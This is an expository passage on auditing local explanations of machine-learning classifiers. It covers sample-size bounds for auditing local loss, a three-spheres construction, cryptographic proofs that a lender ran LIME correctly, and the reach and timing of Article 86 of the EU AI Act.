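Here $x'$ is a record drawn at random from the real data. The local loss $L(x)$ is the share of the region's real records on which the explanation and the network disagree. The local mass $\Lambda(x)$ is the share of all real records that fall in the region.

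Suppose a regulator has 10,000 loan decisions, and one explanation is that the lender rejects applicants who earn under £20,000 and already have a loan. If 500 applicants meet both conditions and the lender rejected 460 of them, the local mass is about 0.05 and the local loss about 0.08. Both quantities are calculated from real records, so a surrogate that fits unrealistic altered inputs well can still have a high local loss.

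The auditor sets an error threshold $\gamma$, counts an explanation as bad if its local loss is at least $\gamma$, and tries to estimate the share of bad explanations. An average of the local losses would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The auditor has only a random sample of $n$ records with their decisions and explanations. The estimate may be off by up to $\epsilon_2$, and explanations within a relative tolerance $\epsilon_1$ of the threshold may count either way. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$, those are the explanations with a local loss between 0.09 and 0.11.

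### How many records an audit needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple auditing method and prove how much data is enough for it. The auditor puts some records aside and checks their explanations against the rest. For each explanation, the auditor finds the other records that fall in its region, skips the explanation if there are too few, and otherwise calculates the share on which $g_x$ is wrong. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method needs

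$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

records, where $\lambda$ is the smallest local mass of any explanation.

The second term is usually the larger. To tell a local loss of 0.09 from one of 0.11, the auditor has to measure it to within 0.01, which takes about $1/0.01^2$, or 10,000, records from the region. If the region holds a share $\lambda$ of the data, the auditor has to collect $1/\lambda$ records on average to get one from the region. For regions that each hold 5% of applicants, the total is about 200,000 records, which a national regulator might obtain from a large bank.

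There is also a lower bound. For any auditor and almost any continuous data, some classifier and some explainer with smallest mass $\lambda$ will make the estimate wrong at least a third of the time if the auditor has no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

records, where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two tolerances. The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the same in every case, and the theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and $\gamma$ to be below 1/3. The explainer in the proof is very simple, since it gives rectangular regions with one answer in each.

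A small version of the proof shows why pooling doesn't help the auditor. Take two lenders whose explanations each cover one of a million equally large regions. The first lender's explanations are wrong on 2%, 8%, 14% or 20% of the records in a region, with each rate equally common and the errors scattered at random. For the second lender, the four rates are about 1.5%, 11%, 11% and 20.5%. If an explanation counts as bad when it is wrong on more than 10% of records, half of the first lender's explanations are bad and three quarters of the second's. But the two sets of rates have the same average, average square and average cube, so any pattern of right and wrong among up to three records from one region is equally likely for both lenders. The auditor learns nothing about which lender is which until four records fall in the same region, which takes around 70,000 records.

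Longer lists of rates can match on more averages, so the auditor has to wait for more records in one region. The number then gets closer to $1/\lambda$, but the gap between the two lenders shrinks, so the bound depends on the tolerances.

Both bounds therefore grow roughly as $1/\lambda$ when the tolerances are small, but they are far apart in size. With $\lambda$ at one in a million, $\gamma$ at 0.1 and both tolerances at 0.01, the constants in the proof imply that 13,000 records can be too few, while the main term of the upper bound is a trillion. The number an ideal auditor would need lies somewhere in between.

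### Three spheres

How small is the local mass likely to be? Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which it has to be tiny. Each record is equally likely to lie on any of three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with radii slightly below 1, exactly 1 and slightly above 1. The network assigns one class to the inner and outer spheres and the other class to the middle one. The explainer has to explain a point on the outer sphere with a linear classifier, and may choose any ball that contains the point as the region. For $d \ge 5$, they state that every such explanation has

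$$L \ge \tfrac{1}{6} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Lambda \le 3^{1-d}$$

This is because a linear classifier divides space with a flat surface, while spheres are curved. A ball cuts a cap out of each sphere. If the caps are wide, a flat surface can pass between the middle sphere and one of its neighbours only along a thin strip. For at least two thirds of the points on the middle cap, the linear classifier gives the point the same class as its partner directly above or below on the neighbouring sphere, although the network gives them different classes. The classifier gets one point in each such pair wrong, so it misclassifies at least a third of the points on these two caps. Together the two caps hold at least half of the data in the ball, so the local loss is at least 1/6. The loss can be lower only if the ball is so small that the caps are nearly flat.

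In ten dimensions, $3^{1-d}$ is $3^{-9}$, or one in 19,683. An explanation with a local loss below 0.1 must therefore apply to at most about one record in 19,700. With the error threshold and the relative tolerance both at 0.1, the main term of the upper bound is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2} = 19{,}683 \times 10{,}000 \approx 200 \text{ million}$$

records, ignoring constants and logarithms. Including them, for an estimate within 0.1 at 95% confidence, raises the figure to about 21 billion. In twenty dimensions, the region could hold at most one record in 1.2 billion.

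These totals are enough to guarantee that the simple method succeeds, but a better method might need far fewer. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't apply to tolerances above 1/48, and the tolerance here is 0.1.

The spheres are also extremely close together. In the proof's ten-dimensional case, the outer sphere is about 0.000003 beyond the middle one, and the inner sphere is less than 0.00000000003 inside it. No real measurements are precise enough to separate classes that close together. So the example proves that a classifier with a short description can force the local mass to be tiny, but it doesn't show how small the mass is for a bank's credit model.

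Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure the local mass of explanations used in practice. They argue that a heat map for a photograph is so specific to that picture that the linear classifier it implies would fail on almost any other natural image. This is plausible, and it would make the local mass close to zero. They expect anchors to be auditable on tables with few columns, where the method looks for rules that cover many records.

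### What passing the audit leaves open

The lower bound is a worst case over classifiers and explainers. Some lenders' explanations are fairly easy to audit, as the example with 5% regions shows. The smallest local mass, $\lambda$, is also a pessimistic summary, since one unusual applicant with a tiny region makes it tiny even if everyone else's region is large. Auditors can still check the large regions, as long as they report how many explanations they skipped.

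Passing an audit doesn't prove that an explanation is honest. If the region contains only the explained record, the local loss is zero but gives no information about any other record. A close match over a larger region can also mislead. In the table with two matching thermometers, an explanation with weights of 51 and −50 gives the same output on every real record as one with weights of a half each, so both would pass, whichever of them describes the network. An explanation can also match the network but be uninformative in the sense of the previous section. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a low local loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

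### What more access allows

Both bounds apply to passive auditors, who receive random records rather than choosing them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing in high dimensions requires a third party with more access, but they leave open which kind of access would be enough.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Random decisions and their explanations | Local loss, in regions with enough real records | Every explanation with a small region |
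| Chosen queries | Local loss in a region of any size | Whether the queries resemble real records |
| Rerunning the explainer | Whether the stated procedure produces the supplied coefficients | Whether the settings suit the reader's question |
| Settings fixed in advance and disclosed | Whether the provider treated all cases alike | What other settings would have shown |
| The whole network and its training data | Gradients, curvature and the network's behaviour on retraining | Whether any short explanation of this network is informative |

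Letting the auditor choose the queries reduces the amount of data needed the most, because the auditor can generate records inside a region instead of waiting for them to turn up. By the same rough count as before, estimating the share of bad explanations to within 0.1 takes about 100 explanations with 10,000 queries each. That is about a million queries, whether the region holds 5% of the data or one record in 19,700. For this to work, the auditor must be able to imitate the real records in the region, and the provider must answer with the network that made the decisions, not a later version.

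Rerunning the explainer is a stricter test because it checks the coefficients. With the same software, settings and seed, the results should match exactly. Without the seed, they should match to within sampling error. For "not good" with 100 random draws, the coefficient of "good" has a standard error of 0.03, so its values in two runs with different seeds should rarely differ by more than about 0.08. If the provider's list showed −0.05 and the auditor's run gave +0.10, the difference of 0.15 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

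A matching rerun still confirms only that the provider did the arithmetic correctly. The coefficient of "good" is +0.10 with equal weights and −0.15 at a width of 0.47, and an auditor could reproduce either one. The provider should therefore fix the features, the fill, the width and the number of samples before the cases come in, and publish these settings.

### Proving that the provider ran LIME correctly

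Lenders often refuse to open their networks to outsiders because the networks are trade secrets. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to provide some of the benefits of access without disclosure. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It either commits to the settings of LIME in the same way or publishes them. With each decision, the applicant receives a prediction, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs.

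The proof covers every step of the explanation. The lender commits to a random number in advance and the applicant sends another. The sum of the two determines the altered inputs, so neither side can choose them to its advantage. The proof then shows that the network's output on each altered input and the weight given to that input are correct. For the regression, it shows that the coefficients are close enough to the best possible ones, which takes less computation than solving the problem again.

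Yadav and colleagues tested this on three tables of personal and credit data with 14 to 23 columns, using 300 altered inputs per explanation. For neural networks explained with ordinary LIME, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors. Checking the proof took at most about 0.12 seconds, and its size was at most about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first finds a nearby point on the other side of the decision boundary, and explains the network there, took nearly five minutes per proof.

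The burden therefore falls mostly on the lender, whereas an audit by pooled decisions puts it on the applicants. But the networks had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, with fewer than 1,000 parameters in total. Every proof has to cover 300 runs of the network, so a proof for a network with millions of parameters would take much more computation. Using 300 altered inputs instead of LIME's usual 5,000 also makes the sampling error about four times as large.

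A valid proof shows that the lender applied the agreed procedure to the committed network. It doesn't show that the surrogate fits the network well or that the lender trained the network in good faith. Yadav and colleagues point out that the latter would take a separate proof of training. If the lender commits to the neighbourhood width but never discloses it, the applicant also can't tell what the coefficients mean.

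### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system to make the decision, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

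Article 86 excludes systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, and it allows for exceptions in EU or national law. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Diagnostic software that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover, so a patient could not rely on the article for an explanation of the software's output.

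Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method, so a bank may use LIME, another explainer or a written account by a loan officer. It also doesn't set a minimum fidelity, require the bank to disclose its settings, or let the applicant query the network. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form would count as appropriate under the Act. Mathematics alone can't settle whether they would, because the article concerns the system's role in a decision rather than the function it computes.

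Public bodies that protect fundamental rights have somewhat more power than applicants. Article 77, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them obtain information and documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority must request the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The documentation could include settings and test results if the provider has recorded them.

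It is harder to say when Article 86 starts to matter. The Act's general date of application is 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. It neither changes Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, nor gives it a date of its own, so the right appears to have existed since 2 August 2026.

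Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, however. The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that no Annex III system is high-risk until those rules apply. If a high-risk system was already on the market before Chapter III applies, the amended Article 111(2) makes the Act binding on its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, this covers Article 86 too, so a bank that keeps an unchanged scoring system could remain outside Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.
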